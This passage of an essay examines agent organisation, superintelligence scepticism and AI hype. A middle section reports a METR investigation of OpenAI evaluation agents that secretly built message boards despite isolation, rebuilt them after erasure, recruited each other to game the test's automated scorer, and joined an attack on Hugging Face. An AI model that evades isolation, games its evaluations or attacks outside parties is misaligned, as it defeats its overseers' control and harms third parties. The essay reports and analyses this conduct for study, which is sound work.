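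*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turns seven historical governments into instructions for groups of agents. In its version of Tang China, one agent plans, another can send the plan back, and six ministries carry it out in parallel. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these groups completed with three AI models.

| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
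|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China (one review, six ministries) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| United States (five reviews in nine stages) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo Japan (four domains working separately) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Mongol Empire (a relay of seven stages) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |

The Tang arrangement ranked first with one model and last with another. With Kimi and Gemini, a lone agent did better than five of the seven governments. Fei and colleagues conclude that no form is best everywhere and that groups of agents should be able to change their form as they go. A group that switched from Tang to Mongol rule between tasks would be unlike any human state, though people could still describe its form at every moment. Fei and colleagues tested only human forms, so they couldn't have discovered a non-human one.

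A better test would let agents organise themselves. Moltbook, a social site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, might have been such a test, but it is hard to tell whether the behaviour there comes from agents or people. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), reporters found within days that people could control accounts and pose as agents.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 a group of AI agents organised itself without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them apart. Many had impossible tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages. It counted over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the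 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The board began when an agent asked for help with its impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger computing allowance. The founder sent it a dossier of findings and let it take over. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Its subordinates also delegated work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to the newcomer.

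The agents' main project was to fool the test's automated scorer. Running some experiments would probably ruin an agent's chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents that had little computing left and urged them to volunteer. When one recruit hesitated, another agent told it to honour its commitment because the result would save hundreds.

The agents also made rules. An agent could own a shared resource, and others could post HOLD to stop work on it or VETO to block a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was supposed to restore the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file from its copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent invited vetoes to a risky plan,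 waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, made its own because the main list had become too long to read comfortably. Other agents copied the second, and METR later counted 19,504 messages from 6 to 13 July that used mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys, though one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

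These agents came from only two models, and about 95 per cent of them from one, so they are the nearest thing so far to Patel's staff of copies. They behaved as if attention was scarce. They sent 24,778 messages to particular recipients. Even if each message had linked a different pair, they would have linked less than 4 per cent of the 719,400 pairs that 1,200 agents can form. They relied on a public board, coordinators and mailboxes instead, and still duplicated work and overwrote each other's files.

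The events of July also seem to complicate Patel's point about private careers. Many agents gave up their own chances for the group and shared discoveries that didn't help them. But their loyalty was to each other, and the group aimed to cheat on its owner's test. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some settings, which may partly explain this behaviour.

The board was impressive as an organisation but not especially wise. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours but held them back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, a kind of mistake that people in offices have also made.

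### Whether people could describe it

Outsiders can describe the board in Turner's terms of positions, roles and norms. It had a founder, a successor, coordinators, recruiters, and rules about ownership and vetoes, and its members appealed to precedent and fairness. Sociologists already have words for all of this, so the incident is not evidence of an organisation beyond human categories. It fits the prediction of Evans and colleagues that groups of machines will take human forms.

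That isn't surprising in agents that learned from human writing, but agents that learned mainly from each other might behave differently. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that distinctions with no human name could spread through a group of agents while its readable messages showed only part of what was going on. The closest thing METR saw was that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. METR attributes this to copies of one model already sharing much of the context when they work on similar tasks.

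Human institutions struggled with the group's speed and size. After an earlier outbreak of messages, OpenAI erased the board on 6 July and restarted its tests the next day, but by the evening of 8 July agents had built two new boards. On 11 July the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. Blunt measures still worked against the agents. Early on 12 July a large fraction of them stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

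Finding out afterwards what had happened was harder. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each had only one million tokens, a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22 years to read them all. A hundred people could do it in under three months, so the record exceeds a single reader in the third sense, much as a very long proof does.

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR warns that their analysis may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. Evans and colleagues recommend that governments use AI systems to check other AI systems, and Ashby's law suggests that inspectors will often have little choice.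 But the model METR used was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

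## Why unfamiliar possibilities sound absurd

In 2020, most people would have thought the story of seven hundred AI agents attacking another company was the plot of a film. Writers on AI have explained in several ways why people dismiss such things before they happen. These explanations can't show that a dismissed claim is true, because people can also reject a false claim for a bad reason.

### Fear and pride

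Some people object that thinking machines would be too dreadful to be possible, which Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation. Intellectuals are likely to feel this strongly, he thought, because they value thinking more than others do and base human superiority on it. He thought such people needed consolation more than a refutation. For example, a translator who has spent thirty years mastering Hungarian has good reason to hope that no program will ever translate it well, and may be quick to accept an argument that none can.

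Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, trace this pride back to Aristotle, who held that only humans have reason. From the third century to the nineteenth, European schools taught logic with a diagram that set humans apart as the rational animals. Hardly anyone minds that a crane can lift more than any human, but Pothos and Widdows think this history helps explain why a machine that talks makes people so uncomfortable.

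Fear doesn't reliably make people disbelieve things. Some people who dread cancer take every headache for a tumour. Not every objection from outside computer science comes from wounded pride, either. The sociologist Harry Collins notes in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics* that people who doubted the detection of gravitational waves made narrow technical points, while AI attracts critics of many kinds. He suggests that anyone who claims to have worked out how humans think may seem to have worked out everything that concerns humans. A lawyer who objects to that may be protecting her status, but she may also know something about law that the engineers don't.

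Turing also offered an explanation that does not involve fear. People have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose, and they conclude that all machines must be like that. He compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

### The absurdity heuristic

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, coined the term "absurdity heuristic" for the habit of judging a claim false because it sounds strange. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic* describes the habit as normally very useful because it helps people detect nonsense. For example, people can dismiss an email offering a share of a dead prince's fortune without investigating it.

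Yudkowsky thinks the heuristic fails when people have better evidence than how absurd a claim sounds. Most things fall when let go, so a rising balloon would sound absurd to someone who had never seen one. But anyone who can compare the balloon's weight with that of the air it displaces can work out that it will rise. The heuristic also fails over long periods, because what counts as normal changes. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the radio inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for telling investors that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers did in 1915.

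Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. This is probably too strong, since we remember de Forest's prediction only because it came true. If people in 1900 heard a thousand absurd-sounding predictions and twenty came true, a historian who collected only those twenty would find that the scoffers were wrong every time, even though they were right about the other 980. Calling each prediction impossible would still have been a mistake, because a 1 in 50 chance of something very important deserves some thought.

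The technology writer Kevin Kelly says on his blog, The Technium, that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one unbelievable. Even if he is right, most unbelievable predictions are wrong too, so this doesn't help anyone pick out the correct ones.

People can't investigate every strange claim. Alexander faced this problem after he mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for an enormous new city in the desert, mainly because it sounded ridiculous. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he imagines a man who hears about evolution and replies that monkeys obviously can't turn into humans, so he needn't think about it further. The man is reasoning badly, but it is hard to say how his reasoning differs from Alexander's about Neom. One difference is that the man would refuse to look at fossils even if biologists offered to show him some. It seems reasonable to use strangeness to choose which claims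 to examine first, as long as it doesn't outweigh the evidence once we have some.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962), in *Profiles of the Future*, collected cases in which experts had wrongly called something impossible and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, people have the facts they need but won't accept what follows from them. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, people reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that we could never know what the stars are made of. Astronomers later found out using the spectroscope, which splits light into its colours.

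Clarke also imagined telling a scientist in about 1890 that two lumps of a certain metal are harmless apart, but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when someone brings them together. The scientist would call this nonsense because energy has to come from somewhere, such as a chemical reaction or a coiled spring, and no source he knew of could supply a millionth of that amount. His knowledge of physics would make a true description of an atomic bomb seem more absurd to him than to a child.

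People who dismiss superintelligence could be making either mistake. Someone who accepts all of Good's premises about machines that design better machines, but can't accept the conclusion, may have lost their nerve. Someone who argues that today's methods will never produce a superintelligence, and infers that no method will, is reasoning as Comte did.

In a later talk, Clarke gave a more ordinary example. When the chief engineer of the British Post Office heard about the telephone, he said that the Americans needed it but the British had plenty of messenger boys. He could imagine delivering messages faster, but not how the telephone would change business and social life. People who picture a superintelligence as a very quick office assistant may be underestimating it in the same way, because they imagine only the same work done faster, which is the first sense of exceeding.

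Anyone can accuse doubters of a failure of imagination. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can also say that the vital facts are still undiscovered. Undiscovered facts could favour either side, so they give doubters a reason to be less certain, but not to expect superintelligence in particular. Clarke himself had plenty of imagination, but in the same talk he said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001.

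### Whatever machines haven't done yet

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote an early history of AI, noticed that people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. This became known as the AI effect. In a passage that Daring Fireball (2016) quotes, she recalls that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, many critics said, "That's not thinking." Packt's *Always one step ahead* gives the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version, that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet", and mentions a method for finding the best route across a map. Programmers now think of this method as ordinary software, though it was a new AI technique in the 1960s.

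Turing had noticed something similar by 1950. When he described how a machine might do a task, people were unimpressed, because they thought any method a machine could use was "really rather base".

If people keep changing the test so that machines always fail, they will never admit that a machine is intelligent. But they may also change the test because they have learned something. It was once reasonable to think that only a generally intelligent being could beat a chess champion. Then programs that could only play chess did so, and people rightly concluded that winning at chess shows less about intelligence than they had supposed.

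In *No Ghost in the Machine*, published in The American Scholar, a critic defends the chorus on other grounds. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The critic infers that each new feat shows only that people have become better at writing instructions. This seems right for the route-finding method, which a person can follow on paper. It fits AlphaZero less well, because people wrote the instructions it learned by, but nobody could have instructed it to use ideas that grandmasters had not yet discovered.

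McCorduck thought that computers don't think if thinking can happen only inside a human skull, but do if it includes making difficult judgements and acting on them. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that our concept of a thinking being depends first on human appearance and then on coherent answers. If so, some of the critics were only using the word "think" as most people do. That hardly affects the argument about superintelligence, which concerns what a machine can do, so someone could deny that machines ever think and still expect one to outdo every living scientist.

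### Resemblance to science fiction

In July 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social effects of AI, criticized fears of superintelligence in his Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He wrote that everyone knows the story of machines that escape control because it is a "persistent trope of science fiction". He also suggested that the claim becomes much more plausible if you replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity".

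That exercise measures how a claim sounds. An optimistic forecast might sound better because it is more likely, or just because it is more pleasant.

Science fiction is a poor guide to how a real machine would behave, because novelists and film-makers need villains and a fight that the heroes can win. If millions of people fear robots because they have seen the same few films, the number of frightened people is little evidence that the fear is justified. A vivid scene can also make an event seem more likely than it is, so science fiction may lead some people to believe that intelligence could exceed ours while making others too embarrassed to take the idea seriously. But none of this makes the idea false. Fiction has depicted things that later happened, such as travel to the Moon, as well as things that have not, such as time travel.

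Kaplan also gives reasons unrelated to films, arguing for example that self-improvement can't continue without limit. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but will never get it to fetch the page before the user asks for it. This is a good argument against unlimited improvement. But it doesn't show that the limit lies below the best humans, so it leaves room for a superintelligence that improves for a while and then stops.

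He also argues that computers have no goals except those that people give them. His evidence was the attack on Hugging Face, reported the day before, in which he thought the AI had simply finished its assigned task. METR's later account of agents that recruited volunteers for a plan to fool the scorer makes that reading harder to accept, though the plan arose from the test they were given.

### Anthropocentric bias

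Some people dismiss what machines already do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes that come from treating humans as the standard.

One mistake is to assume that a system that fails a test lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves. Lakretz and colleagues gave people and language models sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, and people were better at matching the verbs to their subjects. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

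The second mistake is to discount an ability because it works differently from ours. Millière and Rathkopf compare two programs that do sums. One has memorised a giant table of answers and can't really add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table. The other can add, because it has learned a general method, even though no human uses that method. This mistake matters most for superintelligence, because a mind with ideas very unlike ours would presumably also work very differently, and some people would count that against it.

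It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and excuse every failure by the models. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles when the alphabet was in an unfamiliar order, and concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles require counting, which the models do badly without a separate tool. But people have to count in these puzzles too. The excuse is convincing only if the models improve with a counting tool, so researchers need to test this before accepting it.

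The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. Suppose a program draws a bicycle with the chain running around both wheels, and a critic says this proves that the program, unlike a person, doesn't understand how a bicycle works. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to draw bicycles in 2006, some of them made the same mistake. The critic may be right about the program, but many people who own bicycles don't understand them either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls it a bias to hold models to standards that humans wouldn't meet.

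### The same work with a different label

If people are biased against machines, they should rate a piece of work lower when they believe that AI produced it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2025) tested this with creative writing in 16 experiments on more than 27,000 people. Readers rated the same text about 6 per cent lower on average when they believed that AI had written it. The penalty persisted despite various attempts to reduce it.

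Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received sympathetic replies written by AI. Those who were told that a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive than the other participants did.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about why people dismiss superintelligence. A drop of 6 per cent is much milder than calling something absurd. Readers may also have good reasons to care who wrote a text. The same birthday card means more from a friend than from the friend's secretary, and sympathy may be similar. Someone can think less of a machine's poem without doubting that the machine could write it. People also don't always rate machines lower. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found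 that people making numerical estimates relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person.

The most relevant experiment would give people the same argument for superintelligence and vary how strange it sounded. This would be difficult because changing how an argument sounds usually changes what it claims.

### Why believers believe

Psychology can explain belief in superintelligence as easily as it can explain dismissal. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes people who spent years discussing what would happen if someone built a dangerously clever machine. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, many of them began to assume that someone would. Newport thinks they had worried for so long that they couldn't resist seeing their warnings as confirmed, which let them see themselves as potential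 saviours of humanity.

He compares them to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus and never explains how anyone could clone one. An AI safety researcher replied in the comments that the comparison leaves out the money and the experts. The researcher argued that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of people were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take fifteen years instead of five.

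In a 2026 post called *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport wrote that AI company employees who risk catastrophe to build superintelligence are "far too weird" for anyone to expect them to act reasonably. Their weirdness might be a reason to regulate them, but it has no bearing on whether they can build it. Newport also doubts that they can, because superintelligence would need many technical innovations nobody has made.

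People could also believe the idea because they hope it is true. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to let people live indefinitely, co-wrote a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. If such hopes determined forecasts, forecasters would tend to predict that AI will arrive just before they die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked a collection of past predictions and found little sign of this pattern.

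Predictions of disaster have their own appeal, because they make the present generation seem the most important that ever lived. Many religious groups have expected the world to end within their own lifetimes, and people who fear superintelligence sometimes sound like them. Physicists who warned about nuclear war in the 1950s also sounded like them, even though the bombs were real.

People may also believe too readily because language models sound human. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They say even experts attribute human traits to technology without noticing. One assumption they criticise is that tests meant for humans are the right way to evaluate a model. This assumption can make a high score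 look more impressive than it is.

We can find a psychological motive to explain nearly anyone's view of superintelligence. If people fear it, we can say they doubt it because they are in denial, or believe in it because they enjoy the thought of an apocalypse. If they hope for it, we can say they believe in it out of wishful thinking, or doubt it to protect themselves from disappointment. Since we can find such a motive whatever a person thinks, finding one tells us very little about who is right.

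### When an explanation weakens a belief

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but other chemists tested the idea and it held up. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct, not what the book reveals about its authors or its time.

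Still, the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, its reading is no evidence of the temperature outside, even if it happens to be right. Similarly, if someone would believe in superintelligence whatever the facts were, their belief is no evidence for it. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. It applies equally to someone who would doubt superintelligence whatever the facts were.

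We can put this in numbers by using odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. When we learn that someone believes the claim,

new odds = old odds × (chance of believing it if it is true ÷ chance of believing it if it is false)

Suppose we think a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 4. We then learn that a woman who has studied the subject believes it. If we think she was 90 per cent likely to believe a true claim and 30 per cent likely to believe a false one, her belief multiplies the odds by 3, raising them to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If we later learn that she was 90 per cent likely to believe the claim whether or not it was true, her belief multiplies the original odds by 1, and we are back at 20 per cent. A successful debunking removes the support that her belief gave the claim, but it doesn't make the claim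 less likely than it was before we heard from her.

Newport's story does not quite meet this standard. The people he describes changed from "if" to "when" after they saw what ChatGPT could do, and they might not have done so if it had been as dull as earlier chatbots, so their belief seems to have depended partly on the facts. Newport could reply that they would have seized on the next impressive product instead. We could check whether disappointing results have ever made them less confident. The same test applies to doubters. If someone has answered "That's not thinking" to every new feat for thirty years, we should ask what a machine would have to do to change that answer. If nothing would change it, the thirty years of denials are no more informative than the stuck thermometer.

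Pointing to someone's motives also undermines a claim only when the claim rests on that person's word. I. J. Good gave reasons for thinking that a machine could design a better machine, and anyone can examine them without knowing what he hoped or feared. If an accountant who says a company is solvent owns shares in it, that matters to investors who have only his word, but much less to someone who has checked the books.

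## Hype, alarmism and the argument from motive

Outsiders can't check most of what AI companies say about their unreleased systems. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced he was leaving Anthropic. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt, but many critics answered that it worked as one, whatever he intended.

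### How promises help to build a field

Sociologists of expectations study the effects a promise has before anyone knows whether it will come true. Suppose a professor announces that doctors will be growing kidneys in the laboratory within ten years. A foundation gives her money, students choose her subject, and a rival university opens its own kidney centre to keep up. After five years the field has a journal, a conference and some real results, and her next promise sounds more believable than the first.

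*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises research on how promises affect technology, which goes back to Harro van Lente's 1993 work. Promising a technology brings in investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody will deliver it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but investors have to keep paying.

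Promising something can help make it happen. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, which he later changed to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers planned their work around the prediction, which is partly why it held for decades. But this works only for things that are possible, and no amount of investment would have produced a perpetual-motion machine. Brown describes people in biotechnology as thrown back and forth between hype and disappointment.

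Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, observes that people present the future as either an opportunity or a danger, and that both create urgency. A government may pay for research on a machine it fears as readily as on one it hopes will be useful.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time. Ordinary hype tends to be short-lived, because a company whose new kind of insulin fails can't easily claim that it meant something else. But a company that promises a machine with general intelligence can redefine "general", postpone the date and keep raising money.

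This explains how an empty promise could last a long time, but a well-founded one might look the same for years. We can't yet check a forecast of the sea level in 2100 either, so we judge it by the physics behind it. The word "hype" makes this easy to forget. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), which argues that verbs such as "think" and "decide" lead people to overestimate what AI can do, quotes a definition of hype as "misrepresentation and overinflation". By that definition, anyone who calls a claim hype is saying that it is exaggerated. Sociologists often use the word more loosely, for promotion that raises expectations, and such promotion can be accurate.

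### Who counts as serious

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term boundary-work for the ways scientists mark some claims and people as outside science. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a physicist who gave popular lectures in Victorian London. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn thought scientists moved the boundary to wherever it would bring them more authority or money.

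Academics can still be right to exclude a group from their field. Professors in Edinburgh kept out the phrenologists, who wrongly claimed that the bumps on a person's skull revealed their character.

People often use the label "science fiction" to place forecasts about superintelligence outside engineering. They then treat the forecasts as entertainment and discuss their appeal instead of their evidence. Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, an article about Yudkowsky, calls fears of superintelligence "fan fiction". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, says talk of superhuman machines provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction.

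In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) discusses speculation about AI alongside religion and charlatanism, and writes of "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He also objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how such a program would arise. Bostrom's book does have a chapter on possible routes to superintelligence, although readers may find it too sketchy. People would probably learn more from arguing about that chapter than about whether Bostrom's admirers are infantile.

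Calling someone a "doomer" treats their forecast as a matter of temperament. The label is used for Yudkowsky, who thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and for people like Coxon, who put the chance at about 10 per cent. A passenger who thinks a plane has a 10 per cent chance of crashing doesn't expect it to crash, but she has an excellent reason not to board. An essay from the Social Science Research Council describes the superintelligence that doomers expect as a "quasi-magical entity", which makes the forecast sound like superstition before anyone has looked at the reasons for it.

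"Stochastic parrot" began as part of an argument in a 2021 paper, where the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors used it for a program that pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. As a slogan, it also implies that anyone impressed by such a program has mistaken mimicry for understanding. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that many left-wing writers now treat questions about what AI can do as settled by phrases like this, and cites the novelist Cory Doctorow's "spicy autocomplete". Bender may be right about understanding, but the code that OpenAI's agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes theorem compiles whether or not they understood fluids.

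Believers in powerful AI also set limits on whose views count. Bender says in Prospect that journalists listen with awe to anyone from the industry, optimist or pessimist, but put critics in the "sceptics box". O'Sullivan adds that people who analyse the software that manages their own work are often dismissed as Luddites.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product, presents them as frightening instead of exciting, and spreads them to a new audience.

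Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, for example, recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that alarm about disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch. A critic who says that targeted Facebook messages decided the Brexit referendum is telling advertisers that such messages can change people's minds, which helps Facebook sell advertising even if the messages had very little effect.

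Vinsel was mainly criticising people outside the companies. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a later piece in which he complains that progressive academics publicly deplore the harm technology does but study the latest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied his idea to AI. By September 2026 writers were using his term for warnings from the companies' own employees. Those employees aren't repeating someone else's inflated claims, so if they exaggerate, the result is closer to ordinary hype with a frightening message.

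A warning can be criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do, whoever makes it. A doctor who warns that a painkiller can stop a patient's breathing agrees with the manufacturer that the drug is strong, but her warning isn't criti-hype, because they are both right. So people have to find out how powerful a technology is before they can use the term fairly, and by then it adds little to what they have found.

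### The critics in the autumn of 2026

Richard Seymour, the British socialist who wrote the Jacobin article, doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. His best point is that a sincere warning can speed up the work it warns about. People at Anthropic think that if they don't build powerful AI carefully, someone worse will build it carelessly, so the more they fear the technology, the more reason they have to hurry. He writes, "The risk is the justification." This is a serious criticism of how the companies reason, and it would apply even if they were right about the danger, perhaps with more force.

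Seymour also argues that belief in the danger rests on a confusion. We can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm, but we only mean that it behaves in a regular way. He thinks people who fear AI start with goals in this sense and then treat them as real causes that can give rise to further goals, such as staying switched on.

A chess program is a harder case for Seymour than a thermostat. It doesn't want anything either, but it protects its queen because that helps it to win, and nobody had to program it to protect the queen specifically. Its opponent loses whether or not the program has goals in the full sense. Seymour could reply that the program's calculations never extend beyond the board, and that nobody has shown that an AI's intermediate goals would include its own survival. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns what such systems will do, which the difference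 between ascribed and real goals doesn't settle.

According to a summary in the Italian magazine Internazionale, Seymour gives two recent examples of hype. He says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face only did what people had set them up to do. METR's report on the agents' secret message board makes that harder to accept. He also points out that the Navier–Stokes result OpenAI announced built on work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that nobody had peer-reviewed it. He is right to ask who deserves the credit, but the lack of peer review matters less than usual because anyone could run the Lean code.

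The news site Zeteo published a pair of essays, one by Nate Soares, who argued that the threat is real, and one by Paris Marx, a Canadian podcaster who criticises the technology industry. Marx compares Coxon's warning to the plot of a science-fiction film. Marx's better argument is that the industry has an interest in how people imagine the future of AI, so readers should be cautious about treating its members as the most trustworthy narrators of that future. Marx is asking readers to check the claim, which is a weaker position than calling it false.

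O'Sullivan's strongest argument is that forecasters have kept human-level AI between five and twenty years away, which is near enough to justify enormous investment now and far enough away that nobody has to answer for the forecast. He also thinks that companies drop their talk of saving humanity when it conflicts with money. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back. This is good evidence that the board could not control the company, but very weak evidence about what the company's machines will be able to do.

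Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), the book presents the talk of human extinction as a scam. Their case has the advantage of not depending only on motives. If AI is just an elaborate autocomplete that invents references, a company that says AI might end the world is exaggerating whether or not it profits. But the argument is only as good as their account of what AI can do, which people can test against what the systems have done since the book came out.

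In the second Jacobin article, Leigh Phillips accepts that Silicon Valley has sold a lot of nonsense, including blockchain and the metaverse. He replies to his fellow socialists with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers stop listening after false alarms and then a real wolf comes.

### Testing the argument from motive

Much of this criticism relies on a short argument, though few of the critics state it in full:

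1. AI companies gain when people think that their products are dangerously powerful.
2. So they say that their products are dangerously powerful.
3. So the claim is false, or we can ignore it.

The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* has some of the best evidence for the first step. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. When OpenAI let current and former employees sell some of their shares, more than 600 of them made a total of $6.6 billion, or roughly $10 million each. A company that hopes to sell shares to the public has an even stronger reason to seem important.

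The seventeen days are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies usually take longer than that to negotiate such a large sum. Investors also pay for power, and a company can advertise its product's power without mentioning danger, as most do. The critics need to explain how talking about danger helps a company. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher in Darmstadt, suggested an explanation to Barfield. If a company persuades people that its product is too dangerous to trust to anyone else, they depend on the company. Governments may also ask it to help write the rules, and it could favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

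But warnings of danger can also persuade people to shut the company down. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban developing superintelligence. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* drew much the same conclusion in its title. So the first step is only partly true, because companies can gain from warnings but also take a risk by issuing them.

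The second step is the claim that the gain explains the warnings. The gain can't explain where the warnings came from, because Good described a machine that could design better machines fifty years before OpenAI existed. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, remembers hearing the same fears from Bostrom and others more than a decade ago, when there was hardly anything to sell. He didn't believe them then either. Seymour notes that such fears were part of the reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. To that extent the warnings led to the company, though the company could still have benefited from them afterwards.

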